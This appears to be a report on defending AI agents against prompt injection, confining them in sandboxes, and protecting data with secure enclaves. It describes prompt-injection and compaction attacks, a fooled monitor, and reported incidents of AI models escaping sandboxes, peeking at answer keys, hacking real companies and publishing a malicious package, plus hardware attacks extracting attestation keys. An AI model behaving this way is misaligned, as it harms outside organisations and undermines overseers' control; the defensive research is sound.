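A company that needs an assistant for one job can often use something simpler than a general-purpose assistant. In *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025) doubt that general-purpose assistants built on today's kind of language model can offer reliable safety guarantees. They describe six patterns for limited assistants that could be both useful and safe. In all six, untrusted text must be unable to trigger a harmful action once the assistant has read it.

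| Pattern | What the assistant cannot do | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector: the model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees the results | React to anything in the results | It may pick the wrong item on the list |
| Plan, then execute: the model fixes its steps before reading anything | Add or change a step | Planted text can alter the contents of an email |
| Map-reduce: a separate model reads each document and returns, say, yes or no | Pass instructions from a document to the model that acts | A hostile file can get itself counted as an invoice |
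| Dual LLM: one model acts and another reads | Show untrusted text to the model that acts | Planted text can corrupt an extracted value |
| Code, then execute: the model writes a complete program first | Depart from the program | Planted text can alter what the program sends |
| Context minimisation: the system deletes the user's request before the model answers | Let the wording of the request sway the answer | The request still shapes the search for information |

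CaMeL follows the "code, then execute" pattern and adds tags and rules to protect the data. In the most restrictive design, a customer service chatbot might only choose among links to the last order, the password page and the payment page. It needs no tags, because the worst it can do is send a customer to the wrong page. Context minimisation protects against a hostile user. A car buyer might try to talk a dealer's chatbot into a huge discount, so the chatbot turns the request into a database search, deletes the request, and answers from the search results.

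### Attackers that adapt

Nasr's results with the twelve earlier defences showed that a fixed attack is a weak test. Ma and colleagues (2026) and Narisetty and colleagues (2026) let the attacker adapt when they evaluated designs that limit what an assistant can do.

Ma and colleagues used an AI model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, to write the attacks. Its only feedback was how often each attempt succeeded, and it had six rounds to improve its attack on each target. The researchers tested ten defences with five models on 389 combinations of task and attack. The table gives results for eight conditions with GPT-4o-mini, the most vulnerable model.

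| Defence | How it works | Standard attack | Adaptive attack | Tasks completed, no attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 58.6% | 52.4% | 66.7% |
| PIGuard | Filters text | 0% | 28.0% | 43.9% |
| DataFilter | Filters text | 12.6% | 33.4% | 64.9% |
| ProtectAI | Filters text | 7.2% | 15.4% | 47.4% |
| DRIFT | Limits actions, and uses a model to spot conflicting instructions | 2.6% | 6.4% | 49.1% |
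| Progent | Limits actions | 8.2% | 7.7% | 63.2% |
| ROPE | Tracks where sensitive details came from | 6.4% | 4.4% | 59.6% |
| CaMeL | Plans in advance and tracks sources | 0% | 0% | 26.3% |

When the attacker rewrote the attacks, PIGuard went from a perfect score to letting through more than a quarter of them. A filter looks for text that resembles an instruction, and an attacker can rewrite an instruction to resemble ordinary data. DRIFT's failures also more than doubled, and it is the only action-limiting design here that relies on a model to recognise suspicious text. CaMeL's rules depend on where a value came from, not how it is worded, so rewriting did not help the attacker.

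In a few rows the adaptive attack did worse than the standard one, because Ma and colleagues required newly written text. A real attacker could use whichever works better, so the higher of the two figures is the safer guide. ROPE looks like a good compromise, with nearly 60% of tasks completed, but Ma and several others who ran the evaluation also helped develop it.

Narisetty and colleagues, at the security company LaunchSafe, tested only Progent. For each request, Progent has a model list the permitted tools and limits on their use, and an ordinary program then blocks any call the list doesn't allow. The team used a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B, with eight user tasks from each of three AgentDojo environments, and ran everything three times. The standard attack succeeded 25.8% of the time against the undefended assistant and 4.2% with Progent. An adaptive attack, written by hand to influence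 the model that makes the list, succeeded 2.6% of the time.

Adapting the attack may still be worthwhile despite the lower figure, because Narisetty and colleagues suspect that their disguise also made the assistant less inclined to obey. No attack worked in the office tasks even without a defence, so the comparison depends on the other two environments. Progent also reduced completed tasks from 45% to 27% under the standard attack, and needed about 15 times as many calls to the model.

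Both teams gave their attackers few resources. Nasr and colleagues used far more, but did not attack a design that limits actions. The evidence so far favours such designs over filters, and it is clear why they do better, but nobody has tested them against the kind of attack that broke the earlier defences.

Newer models also make the choice harder. With no defence, the adaptive attack succeeded against Claude Haiku 4.5 only 1.8% of the time, and CaMeL reduced this to 0.5%. Someone whose assistant books restaurants would probably go without CaMeL to avoid losing 30 percentage points of completed tasks. A bank might accept that loss, especially since the Opus 4.5 results show that a low success rate can rise a lot when attackers get a hundred attempts instead of six.

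### Tasks whose plan depends on what the assistant reads

Some requests require the assistant to follow instructions in text it retrieves. For example, one AgentDojo task asks the assistant to do everything on a to-do list at a web address. The assistant can't plan the work without reading the list, and anyone who can edit the list can give the assistant orders.

Ma and colleagues sorted tasks by how much the user leaves open. With PIGuard in place, the adaptive attack on GPT-4o-mini succeeded in 17% of cases where the request specified everything, 31% where some details came from a document, and 54% where a document determined what to do. The last figure comes from only 24 cases. Progent, DRIFT and ROPE kept the success rate at or below 11% in every group, but Progent and DRIFT often did so by allowing the assistant only to read, so it could not carry out a to-do list.

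*AgentDyn* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026) contains 60 tasks that all require the assistant to change its plan along the way. In each task, the assistant must also follow at least one legitimate instruction that it finds, such as a checkout page's request to log in first. Without a defence, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 3.5 completed between 52% and 60% of the tasks. With CaMeL, none of them completed any. No attack succeeded either, but this is weak evidence that CaMeL can protect a working assistant, since no tasks were completed. Li, Wen and colleagues attribute this failure to CaMeL's fixed plan. Missing rules may also have contributed, as Ma and colleagues did not test CaMeL on this benchmark because it would have needed extensive new rules.

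How much this matters depends on how common such tasks are. Li and colleagues count 6 among AgentDojo's 97, while Costa and colleagues' classification gives about 20. Real tasks probably include more surprises than a benchmark does. The loss may be avoidable, though. On the 60 harder tasks, GPT-4o-mini completed 43% with ROPE and 47% without it, and at most 3% of attacks succeeded. The drop was larger for Gemini 2.5 Flash, from 37% without ROPE to 25% with it.

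### Rules, labels and false bills

Someone has to write the rules that CaMeL and FIDES enforce and decide which sources to label as trusted. The trusted part of these systems therefore includes the rules and labels as well as the interpreter. According to Narisetty and colleagues, none of the systems they surveyed specifies fully enough how to assign the labels. For instance, most designs treat the user's request as trusted, but the user may have pasted in text from a hostile website.

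The difficulty is clearest in an AgentDojo task that asks the assistant to pay a bill stored in a file, which also contains the account number. If the rules allow only account numbers the user has typed, the assistant can't pay the bill, but if they allow numbers from bills, it will pay a forged one. The forgery needs no instructions to the assistant, and it might well fool a human clerk.

Fei, Fei and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Agent Authorization Across Context Compaction*, prove a limit here that uses total variation distance, the measure that also limits detectors of AI-written essays. Take any system that decides from the text alone whether to allow a payment. If it accepts the account in a genuine record with probability p and the account in a forged one with probability q, then

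p − q ≤ TV,

where TV is the distance between genuine and forged records. An attacker who imitates the genuine format perfectly makes TV zero, and the system must then accept forgeries as often as real bills. A better model would not help. The way out is to authenticate the source, for example by accepting bills only through a channel that the supplier alone can use.

Systems such as CaMeL can ask the user to approve a doubtful action, but people who see many such requests start approving them without reading them. An attacker can also write a forgery meant to convince both the user and the assistant.

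False content can also do harm even when there is no action to block. If the outsider writes in the email that a late project is ahead of schedule, Dana may receive a wrong summary from an address she trusts. Debenedetti and colleagues explicitly left this problem out of CaMeL's aims. They also demonstrated two ways CaMeL can leak information indirectly. More generally, if an assistant sends a message only when a private file mentions a merger, anyone who sees the message go out learns something about the file, whatever the message contains.

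### Long sessions and use in products

Designs like Progent also depend on knowing which words are the user's, and this can become unclear in long sessions. A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once. When a session approaches the limit, the software has a model summarise the earlier conversation and continues from the summary, a step called compaction. Fei and colleagues recorded 1,108 automatic compactions in the coding agents Claude Code and Codex, and in every one the software inserted the summary as if it were a message from the user.

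They then studied how this affects Progent in AgentDojo. In one example, a user asks a banking assistant about spending in March. The assistant reads a transaction containing a planted instruction to pay the attacker, and Progent blocks the payment because answering the question did not require one. After compaction, the summary lists the blocked payment as unfinished work. Progent treats this as the user's request and permits exactly one transfer, to the attacker. Across 100 pairs of tasks and attacks, 31 attacks succeeded after compaction with Progent, and 33 with no defence.

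Stronger models write safer summaries and usually flag a planted order as suspicious, but they rarely flag a false account number in an ordinary-looking notice. In one test, the user had already said whom to pay, and a notice gave a different account number. Progent never allowed payment to the false account when it worked from the user's own words. When it worked from a leading model's summary, it allowed the payment in 91% of cases with one model writing the permissions, and in 59% with another.

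Fei and colleagues had changed Progent to write new permissions for each request. Progent's own integrations write them once per session, which avoids this failure but makes the assistant less useful for later requests. In sessions with two tasks, assistants with fixed permissions completed the second task in 7 of 60 cases, compared with 41 of 60 for those given new permissions for each request.

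The researchers give the assistant and the permission system different things to read. The software attaches a cryptographic tag to each user message when it arrives and later passes these messages, complete and unaltered, to the model that writes the permissions, while the assistant still works from the summary. With this change, no attacker's action went through in 40 attacked sessions. The change also withstood eight attacks designed to defeat it.

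Products have begun to use parts of these designs. According to Fei and colleagues, some have reviewers that compare each proposed action with the user's messages, and OpenAI has added a filter to Codex that is similar in purpose to their remedy but simpler. Their own version of that filter accepted some old messages that an attacker had replayed through files the agent could edit. Microsoft has published code for FIDES, and Narisetty and colleagues mention a deployed version that treats data as trusted if someone forgets to label it. A developer can avoid that risk by making "untrusted" the default, but missing labels will then block more tasks.

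## AI agents confined to sandboxes

An AI agent can do damage even when nobody has planted a hostile instruction. Suppose a developer asks an agent to fix a failing test in a project on her laptop, which also holds her photos and the password to her company's live customer database. The agent might delete the wrong folder by mistake, or change records in the database to make the test pass. To rule out such damage by assessing the agent, she would have to know how it will behave in every situation it meets.

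A developer can give an AI agent a copy of the project and nothing else. Engineers call this least access, or least privilege, meaning that a program gets only the access its task needs. They usually enforce it with a sandbox, a restricted computing environment that limits what the program inside can reach. If a password is not in the sandbox, it cannot leak from there, and Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* points out that this holds whether the threat is a careless user, an outside attacker or the model itself. The sandbox does not check the agent's work, so the developer still needs good tests.

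Researchers in AI control study how to get useful work safely from AI models that might be trying to misbehave. The same caution makes sense even for an agent without bad motives. According to Anthropic, Claude models have left a sandbox to finish a task, searched a project's history for the answers to a coding test, and worked out which benchmark they were taking so they could decrypt its answer key. More capable models make fewer mistakes but are better at finding workarounds that nobody thought to forbid.

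### Approving each action or setting limits

Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, runs on the user's own computer. At first, it could read files freely but had to ask before it changed a file, ran a command or used the network. Users approved about 93% of these requests. Most were probably harmless, so users could have approved that many even if they had checked each one carefully. But Anthropic found that people paid less attention to each request as they saw more of them, and that this began within weeks of the launch.

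In October 2025, Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* introduced a sandbox as an alternative to asking the user for permission. The user's operating system enforces limits on every command the agent runs. The agent can read files but can change only those in the project folder, and it has no network access by default. Within these limits it mostly works without asking, and the number of permission requests fell by 84%.

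The network limit matters because the agent can still read a great deal. If it finds a password, it can do little with it when it cannot send anything out. In an internal exercise in February 2026, an Anthropic researcher tricked a colleague into giving Claude Code instructions that looked routine but included sending the colleague's login details to an outside address. Claude did so in 24 of 25 attempts. The request came from the user, so a reviewer checking whether the agent was following the user's wishes would have seen nothing wrong. A sandbox that blocked the connection would have kept the login details from being sent in all 24 cases.

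Anthropic has also built an "auto mode" that relies on detection, with a second AI model reviewing the agent's actions in place of the user. The reviewer stops about 83% of "overeager" actions, which go beyond what the user wanted, and wrongly blocks about 0.4% of harmless ones. If one action in 1,000 is overeager, then out of 100,000 actions the reviewer will stop about 83 of the 100 overeager ones and about 400 harmless ones, so more than four in five of its blocks will be mistakes.

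That would be intolerable in a cheating case, but a blocked agent just reads the reason and tries something else. The 17 overeager actions that get through are more worrying. Anthropic therefore describes auto mode as one layer of protection inside a sandbox, not a replacement for the sandbox.

### Weak points in the boundary

A sandbox protects a computer from the program inside it. (Protecting a program from the computer's owner takes special hardware.) That protection depends on the software that enforces the sandbox's limits and on the list of what those limits allow, and either can be wrong.

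Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work, runs its code in a virtual machine, a simulated computer with its own files. The list of permitted network destinations included Anthropic's service, which Cowork needs to work. An outsider reported that a planted file could make Claude upload the user's documents through that service to an attacker's account.

The sandbox had enforced its list correctly, but the list specified only where data could go, not whose account could receive it. The request for two numbers that multiply to 8051 has the same kind of gap. Anthropic closed the gap in the sandbox by letting through only requests that carry the user's own session credential. It now reads such lists more strictly, treating each permitted destination as permission to do anything possible there.

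In Anthropic's experience, widely used isolation software has held up well, while the parts its own engineers added have failed. But capable models can now find flaws in sandboxes. In September 2026, Anthropic reported that an outside tester had seen Claude Mythos 5.1 use a flaw in its sandbox to read files outside it. Anthropic rated the incident as low severity. OpenAI had disclosed a much more serious case on 21 July, in which several of its models broke out of an isolated test through a previously unknown flaw and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

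### Four security tests that reached real systems

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search the records of its own security tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes the three incidents that the company found in 141,006 test runs. In August, the company found a fourth incident in records that the first search had missed. It then widened the search to about 481 million records and found nothing else as serious.

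All four incidents began as exercises, built by the outside firm Irregular, in which a model had to break into a fictional company's computer and retrieve a hidden piece of data. The instructions told the model that it had no internet access, but Anthropic and Irregular had misunderstood each other, and the exercise machines could reach it. Unlike OpenAI's models, the Claude models did not need to exploit a new flaw to get out.

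| Model | What it did | How the run ended |
|---|---|---|
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Accidentally cut off its target, then entered an outsider's machine and read one person's information | It used up its computing budget |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Mistook a real company for a fictional one with nearly the same name, in four separate runs, and took user data | In the run that Anthropic studied most closely, the company's system stopped responding |
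| Claude Mythos 5 | Published a malicious package in a public software repository, which 15 outside systems installed, and entered a security company's database | The session timed out |
| Internal research model | Lost its target when the exercise shut it down, then broke into one outside system | It recognised a real company and stopped |

Everyone assumed that the exercises were sealed, so Anthropic had switched off the safeguards that come with its released models, because those safeguards would have interfered with a test of hacking ability. The instructions didn't limit where the model could look, and nobody monitored the runs closely enough to notice that the sandbox had failed. Each of these choices was reasonable if the sandbox worked, but they all relied on that assumption, so when the sandbox failed, these other protections were missing too.

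Telling the models that they had no internet access did not stop them from using the internet. It probably made matters worse by giving them a reason to treat every real system they found as part of the exercise. A technician could have tested the claim before the exercise began by trying to reach an outside address from each machine. Anthropic's list of measures that could have prevented the incidents includes careful checks of every internet path, live monitoring, and instructions that name the permitted targets.

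Meta and Google had similar failures. Both confirmed that their models had entered real companies' systems during tests (CNN, *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing*, 2026; The Indian Express, *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI*, 2026).

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, deliberately gave Claude Mythos 5 internet access for a hacking exercise, which was its normal practice at the time. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model went beyond the exercise in 9 of 43 runs, in ways that affected real people and organisations. AISI had misjudged how much access the task needed, and it no longer provides internet access as standard in such tests.

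### How Anthropic judged the models

In July, Anthropic thought the incidents were closer to an operational failure than to misalignment (behaviour that conflicts with what a model's developers intend). The models' written reasoning often described the internet as simulated, and Anthropic took this largely at face value. Anthropic changed its mind in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, published on 9 September. It found "biased reasoning", in which a model interprets evidence selectively to justify its actions, and "recklessness", a tendency to keep pursuing a task even when this could do harm.

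The evidence is strongest for Mythos 5. Researchers showed the responses it had received from outside systems, one at a time, to separate copies of the model. The copies judged that 79% of the responses probably came from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly recognised signs of the real internet in only about 1% of its actions.

The researchers then replayed the run from the point where Mythos 5 was about to commit to publishing the package, and added signs that the internet was real. The model acknowledged that its target might be real in 88% of replays, up from about 11%, but it acted outside the sandbox as often as before, in about 45% of replays. It stopped publishing the package by that route only when told explicitly that it had reached a live machine on the public internet, and even then it looked for a simulated way to publish it in 22% of replays.

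Opus 4.7, by contrast, recognised that the company was real but assumed that the exercise covered it. In replays, it accessed the company's system 69% of the time. When a notice on the system forbade access, the rate fell to 23%, and nearly all of that access was just reading. A direct note from the operator reduced the rate to zero.

Unlike a blocked connection, instructions also became less effective as the agent kept working. When researchers reminded Mythos 5 to stay within the systems named in its task, it stopped 90% of the time if the reminder was the last thing it had read, but only 40% of the time if it had taken three more turns since then.

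The research model's decision to stop depended heavily on chance. When researchers replayed the run from that point, the model backed off within ten actions only 5.5% of the time. When told that it could end the task without penalty if the exercise had broken down, it quit every time within four turns of losing its target. The early version of Opus 4.6 had tried to quit eight times, but a fault in the test software kept the run going. In the impossible coding tasks of Zhong and colleagues, an option to ask for human help also sharply reduced cheating by some models. Adding an exit is a small change to the task, and an agent that can stop honestly has less to gain from continuing.

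Anthropic found no sign that any of the models had pursued a goal of its own or tried to hide its actions. It also concluded that the incidents would not have happened if the exercises had been isolated as intended. That conclusion does not depend on what the models believed, which Anthropic's researchers found hard to establish even with several weeks of work and access to the models' internal states.

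### Results from a deliberately weakened sandbox

Anthropic now creates weak sandboxes on purpose to see what its models will do. *Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren* (O'Rahilly and Kaviani, 2026) describes a test that gives a model a routine task and leaves something outside the sandbox that would help finish it. Recent Claude models reach outside in a fifth to a third of cases, but they go on to misbehave there far less often than earlier models did.

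Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.2 in November 2026 with results from a weakened-sandbox test, probably the same one. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the new model used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 3.3% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 39% for Mythos 5.

These percentages measure how often a model takes something it should leave alone when nothing prevents it and doing so would help. They don't measure whether the model could break out of a sound sandbox, or predict how often an agent will misbehave in ordinary work, where such opportunities are presumably rarer. The drop from 39% to about 3% is large, but the gap between the two newest models means very little, because a test would need about 60,000 scenarios per model to distinguish 3.1% from 3.3% with the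 usual statistical confidence.

Even at a rate of 3.1%, the sandbox is still necessary. If a company's agents came across 100 such opportunities, and each carried an independent 3.1% risk, the chance of at least one misuse would be about 96%. O'Rahilly and Kaviani found that simple measures could cut how often models reached outside the sandbox by up to 96%. They tried describing the sandbox and its rules to the model, and giving it a way to report weaknesses. For a model that reached outside in 30% of cases, a 96% cut would lower the rate to about 1.2%.

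The models may also have behaved well because they suspected a test. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) examines Anthropic's separate behavioural audits of Mythos 5.2. In 43% of the audit records, researchers' tools for reading the model's internal states linked an awareness of being tested to a specific choice the model made. The figure for Opus 5.5 was 36%. Cheema objects that Anthropic offers little or no estimate of how much this awareness changes behaviour, or in which direction.

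A model that suspects it is being tested might behave better because it expects someone to read the record, or worse because it thinks nothing it touches is real. When Anthropic recreated the hacking exercises in simulation, Mythos 5 did something severely harmful in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Opus 5 and 33% for Mythos 5.1. The two newer models did so only when they had correctly stated that the environment was fake.

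AISI and Anthropic have disagreed about the cause of the improvement since Mythos 5. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) describes the two explanations as better training and awareness of being evaluated. Both could be true, and it is not possible to tell them apart from the falling percentages alone.

### Useful work needs access

One objection to sandboxes is that an agent can't do much inside one. When Claude runs code in its chat product, claude.ai, it uses a temporary container on Anthropic's servers. It can hardly harm the user's computer from there, but it also can't work on the user's files. Employers want agents that can do more. A year before Anthropic described its sandboxes, it would have refused to give Claude enough access to take down an internal service. Such access is now routine because it helps the company's developers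 get more done.

An agent can be given partial access to a resource. For example, an agent that analyses sales can read the database without being able to change it. Cowork lets the user share a folder as read-only, as editable without permission to delete, or as fully editable. Limits can also give an agent more freedom. Claude Code can run commands without stopping to ask for permission because they run in a sandbox.

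Confinement has practical drawbacks too. Anthropic first ran all of Cowork inside a virtual machine, so the product was unusable whenever the virtual machine failed to start. The company later moved the agent out of the virtual machine and confined only the code that the agent ran. Claude could then help the user fix a fault, and the virtual machine still limited what the code could reach.

However, some tasks need the same access that makes them dangerous. An agent that repairs a live payment system must be able to change it, and no sandbox can allow the right change while blocking every wrong one. Data-flow rules can limit what the agent sends and to whom, but they cannot ensure that a repair is sound. The operator can let the agent prepare the change on a copy, run tests, and ask a person to approve the final step. People would probably consider one important request a day more carefully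 than the fiftieth of the morning, though Anthropic's figures do not measure this. If the work is too urgent for that process, the operator has to rely on the model's judgement and on being able to undo its mistakes.

### The disposition behind a locked door

A sandbox can keep an agent from misusing a password without making it less willing to do so. If the password is out of reach, an agent that would misuse it and one that would not may leave identical records. Hidden coding tests have the same drawback. An operator who sees no misuse in the records may credit the agent's character instead of the sandbox, and give the agent more access later.

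The 2026 incidents partly support this objection. Anthropic's checks before release had not shown that Mythos 5 could behave so recklessly, and the company found out because the isolation failed. If the exercises had been properly isolated, the outside organisations would have been safe, but Anthropic might have gone on underestimating the problem.

A well-designed sandbox can record every attempt to cross its boundary, including those that fail. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) introduced monitors that halt a test or training run when a model probes its sandbox or unexpectedly reaches the internet. A blocked connection is not conclusive evidence of misconduct, because agents often try to download software for innocent reasons. But the operator can use it to decide where to investigate, and the attempt has done no harm.

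Operators get this evidence only if someone has arranged to collect it. The virtual machine that confined Claude in Cowork also kept out the security software that companies use to monitor their employees' computers. As a remedy, Anthropic lets administrators retrieve a log of events afterwards, which it admits is not the same as live monitoring.

A person or program also has to interpret the record correctly. Anthropic tested one of its monitors on the Mythos 5 incident and found that it flagged only about 1% of the model's actions, because the model's written reasoning led the monitor to treat everything as simulated. When researchers removed the reasoning, it flagged about half of the actions. A network log could have shown that the model was connected to the real internet without relying on the model's reasoning.

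Tests such as Siren are another reply to the objection, because they let a developer look for a bad disposition where acting on it does little damage. They are less informative if the model recognises them, and they cover only the temptations that someone thought to build. The misconfiguration produced roughly a hacking exercise that mixed signs of simulation and reality and had no solution within its permitted targets, and Anthropic had never tried such an exercise.

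Developers also have to work on the model's disposition, because the same model will run in many sandboxes and some of them will have flaws. Anthropic trained two versions of Mythos 5. One version's training included tasks it could not legitimately finish, and it earned a reward on those only by accepting failure. The other version was trained without those tasks and was also penalised for asking unnecessary questions. Employees found the second version much more usable, and it scored only slightly worse in Anthropic's safety tests at the time, so the company released it. Anthropic now calls leaving out those tasks a mistake, and thinks it probably contributed to the model's unusually bad behaviour.

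## Secure enclaves that show which program is running

Someone who sends private data to a company's server needs the data protected from the people who run the server, which is the opposite of what a sandbox does. Suppose a patient photographs a blood test result and asks an AI model in the cloud what it means. Encryption protects the photograph on its way to the server, but the server has to decrypt it before the model can read it, and the patient cannot see what happens to it after that.

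Detection hardly helps, because copying a file leaves no trace on the patient's phone. The company may also leak data by accident. Apple's *Private Cloud Compute*, which describes the design of Apple's own AI servers, notes that an update may add logging that happens to record private data, or an administrator may copy private data while backing up a faulty server. Under a privacy policy, the patient has to trust the staff to behave well and avoid such mistakes. Even with audits, the patient has to trust them between the auditor's visits.

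A secure enclave is a hardware-protected area of a computer, designed to stop the machine's owner from reading or altering its contents. Remote attestation is a statement, signed by the hardware, that identifies the running program to a distant party. Together, they let the patient's phone check the program before sending the photograph.

Homomorphic encryption lets a computer calculate with data without decrypting it, so in principle the server could process the photograph without having access to the image. But according to Trail of Bits' *PCC* (2024), a review of Apple's design, this method was still too slow for large AI models, which leaves enclaves as the practical option.

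### How a phone checks a distant server

The details differ between chips, but the usual procedure has five steps.

1. The processor encrypts the enclave's memory with a key that stays inside the chip. As SiliconANGLE (2025) explains for AMD's version, even the server's operating system cannot decrypt it.
2. As the program loads, the hardware computes its hash, a short code that serves as a fingerprint.
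3. The chip signs a statement containing the hash and a public encryption key. Only the enclave has the matching private key.
4. The phone checks that the signature comes from a genuine chip, and that the hash is on a list of approved programs.
5. If both checks succeed, the phone encrypts the photograph with the enclave's public key and sends it.

Any change to the input gives a completely different hash. With SHA-256, a common hash function, the hash of "hello" begins 2cf24dba and the hash of "Hello" begins 185f8db3. Nobody knows a practical way to write a second program with the same SHA-256 hash as an existing one.

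Suppose the approved program is this:

```
def answer(prompt):
    reply = model(prompt)
    return reply
```

Its hash, shortened and invented for this example, is 7c1e. An employee who wants to collect users' questions adds one line:

```
def answer(prompt):
    reply = model(prompt)
    save(prompt)
    return reply
```

The replies are the same as before, so an outcome check could not reveal the change. But the new program's hash, e09b, is not on the phone's list, so the phone sends nothing.

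If the employee edited the statement to read 7c1e, the signature would no longer match. If the employee forwarded a genuine statement from an unaltered server, the phone would accept it and encrypt the photograph, but only that server could decrypt the photograph. The employee's best option is to get e09b onto the approved list, so the photograph's security depends heavily on who keeps the list and who can read the programs on it.

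### What Apple publishes

Apple launched Private Cloud Compute (PCC) in 2024 to handle requests from its AI features that are too demanding for a phone or laptop. PCC runs on servers with Apple's own chips. The servers have no remote login for administrators and no general-purpose logging, and only kinds of data specified in advance can leave them. The server deletes the user's data after each reply. It also encrypts its storage with a random key and replaces the key at every restart, which makes any data left there by mistake unreadable.

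Apple records the hash of every version of the server software in a public log, and removing an entry would be detectable. Users' devices send data only to servers whose attested hashes match the log. To get phones to accept a version that saved users' questions, Apple would have to list that version publicly and permanently.

However, Apple promises to publish the software itself only within 90 days of listing its hash, or when relevant updates are available, whichever is sooner. Phones may therefore trust a program for up to three months before any outsider has inspected it. The log can't stop Apple from listing a bad program, but it preserves evidence that researchers can examine later.

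According to Apple's *Security research on Private Cloud Compute*, researchers can run the server software on an ordinary Mac with an Apple chip, send requests to demonstration models, and modify the software to see how it responds. Apple has released the source code for some important components, including the program on the user's device that enforces the check. For the rest, researchers have only the machine code, which takes much longer to understand. Apple pays up to $1 million for a remote attack that lets an outsider run any code on a server with any privileges, and up to $50,000 for an accidental leak caused by a configuration error.

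### What a PCC user still has to trust

Trail of Bits praised the design but warned that attestation gives users only limited guarantees, because Apple effectively owns the keys. If Apple certified a signing key that it kept outside any enclave, it could sign a statement containing an approved hash while running a different program. Apple also writes the software on the phone that checks the statement. PCC therefore protects users much better against a careless employee or an intruder than against Apple choosing to deceive them.

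Users also depend on how Apple builds its servers. Apple takes high-resolution images of the components, seals each server with a tamper switch, and inspects it again at the data centre while an outside observer monitors the process. A server must go through these steps before it gets the certificate that phones check for. Phones cannot repeat the inspections, so Apple commissions an independent audit of the system that prepares the servers for use. Users therefore still have to place some trust in people's conduct, but the audit is a narrower task than watching everything the staff do with users' data.

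Apple tries to prevent an attacker who takes over a server from using it to target a chosen person. The phone encrypts each request so that only some of the servers can decrypt it, and the software that picks those servers doesn't know who the user is. Suppose an attacker controls one of 10,000 servers and the phone encrypts each request for 50 of them. The attacker could then read at most 0.5% of requests, and someone who sends ten requests would have at most about a 5% chance of having any exposed (1 − 0.995¹⁰).

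The attacker would also struggle to recognise that person's requests, because an outside company relays them and hides the phone's internet address. But Trail of Bits points out that nobody can strip all the personal details from the request itself. For example, a photographed blood test usually has the patient's name on it.

### Google's servers, and Apple's software on them

Google's *Private AI Compute in the cloud* (2025) describes a similar service for its Gemini models. The service runs on AMD processors with encrypted memory and on Google's own AI chips, which are in machines that administrators cannot log in to. The phone checks the first server, which then checks the others that handle the request. Google publishes the hashes of its server programs, and an outside auditor has reviewed the system.

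In the first release, however, the servers' attestations had to match reference values that Google kept internally. Outsiders could not inspect the attestation evidence, although Google planned to allow this later. Google's users therefore had to rely more on the company and its auditor than Apple's users did.

On 8 June 2026, Apple announced that it would also run PCC in Google's data centres. Apple had developed its newest AI models with Google, and the most demanding tasks needed NVIDIA's chips. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* describes a combination of NVIDIA graphics processors, Intel processors with an enclave technology called TDX, and Google's Titan security chip. Apple still decides which software its devices will trust. It planned to phase in all the protections during a summer preview.

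Apple keeps its own permanent record of every piece of Google hardware in the system. For components that could leak users' data, the attestation must also rely on at least two independent manufacturers, so a flaw in one company's chips should not be enough to make a phone accept a false attestation. These precautions go beyond how enclaves are usually used, and researchers had shown the previous October why they might be useful.

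### Three attacks on server memory

An enclave's data travels between the processor and separate memory modules. Chips encrypt it on the way, but anyone with access to the machine can put a small circuit board, called an interposer, between a module and its socket. In October 2025, researchers published three attacks that used this method. Kaspersky's *Hacking TEEs in server infrastructure* describes the first two, WireTap and Battering RAM, which teams in the United States and Europe developed independently.

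| Attack | Memory type | Enclave technology defeated | Cost of equipment | What the attacker could do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM | DDR4 | Intel SGX, AMD SEV-SNP | Under €50 | Extract protected data, and corrupt or replay encrypted memory |
| WireTap | DDR4 | Intel SGX | Up to about $1,000 | Get at protected data by intercepting memory traffic |
| TEE.fail | DDR5, a newer type | Intel SGX and TDX, AMD SEV-SNP | Under $1,000 | Extract secret keys, including those that sign Intel attestations |

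The cost given for Battering RAM comes from KU Leuven, the Belgian university where part of the team worked, and the upper figure for WireTap comes from Keysight's *Security Highlight* (2025). Battering RAM's interposer behaves normally while the computer starts, so it passes the startup checks. Its makers explain, on a website quoted by The Hacker News (2025), that it can later turn malicious "with just a flip of a switch" and redirect protected memory addresses to locations the attacker controls.

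The TEE.fail attack did the most damage to attestation. Chuang, Seto and colleagues explain in *Poster*, a short conference paper on it, that the chips' memory encryption is deterministic, so the same data in the same place always looks the same when encrypted. An observer who cannot decrypt a value can still recognise it when it reappears there.

When the processor signs a statement, it uses a secret one-time number. It processes this number in small pieces, looking up an entry in a table in memory for each one. The researchers recorded what each encrypted entry looked like as the processor filled the table, then watched which entries it read back. The order of the reads revealed the one-time number.

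That number gives away the permanent signing key. In ECDSA, a standard signature method, a signature consists of two public numbers, r and s, where

s = (z + r × d) / k.

Here z is the hash of the message, d the permanent key and k the one-time number. The arithmetic uses remainders after division by a fixed prime, but the algebra is the same. Anyone who knows k can rearrange the equation to get d = (s × k − z) / r. Chuang and colleagues extracted an attestation key from a fully updated Intel machine by observing only one signing operation.

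With the key, they could sign a false attestation on any computer. In the blood test example, the phone would receive a valid signature and the hash 7c1e, and send the photograph to a machine with no enclave. The researchers also presented an attestation from an NVIDIA processor in another computer as their own, and ran AI programs without any of the promised protection.

### Is physical access a fair exception?

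Intel and AMD consider these attacks out of scope because they did not design their server enclaves to withstand someone with physical access to the machine. SC Media reported that neither company planned to release a fix for TEE.fail. According to Chuang and colleagues, Intel says that a software update cannot change how existing processors encrypt memory.

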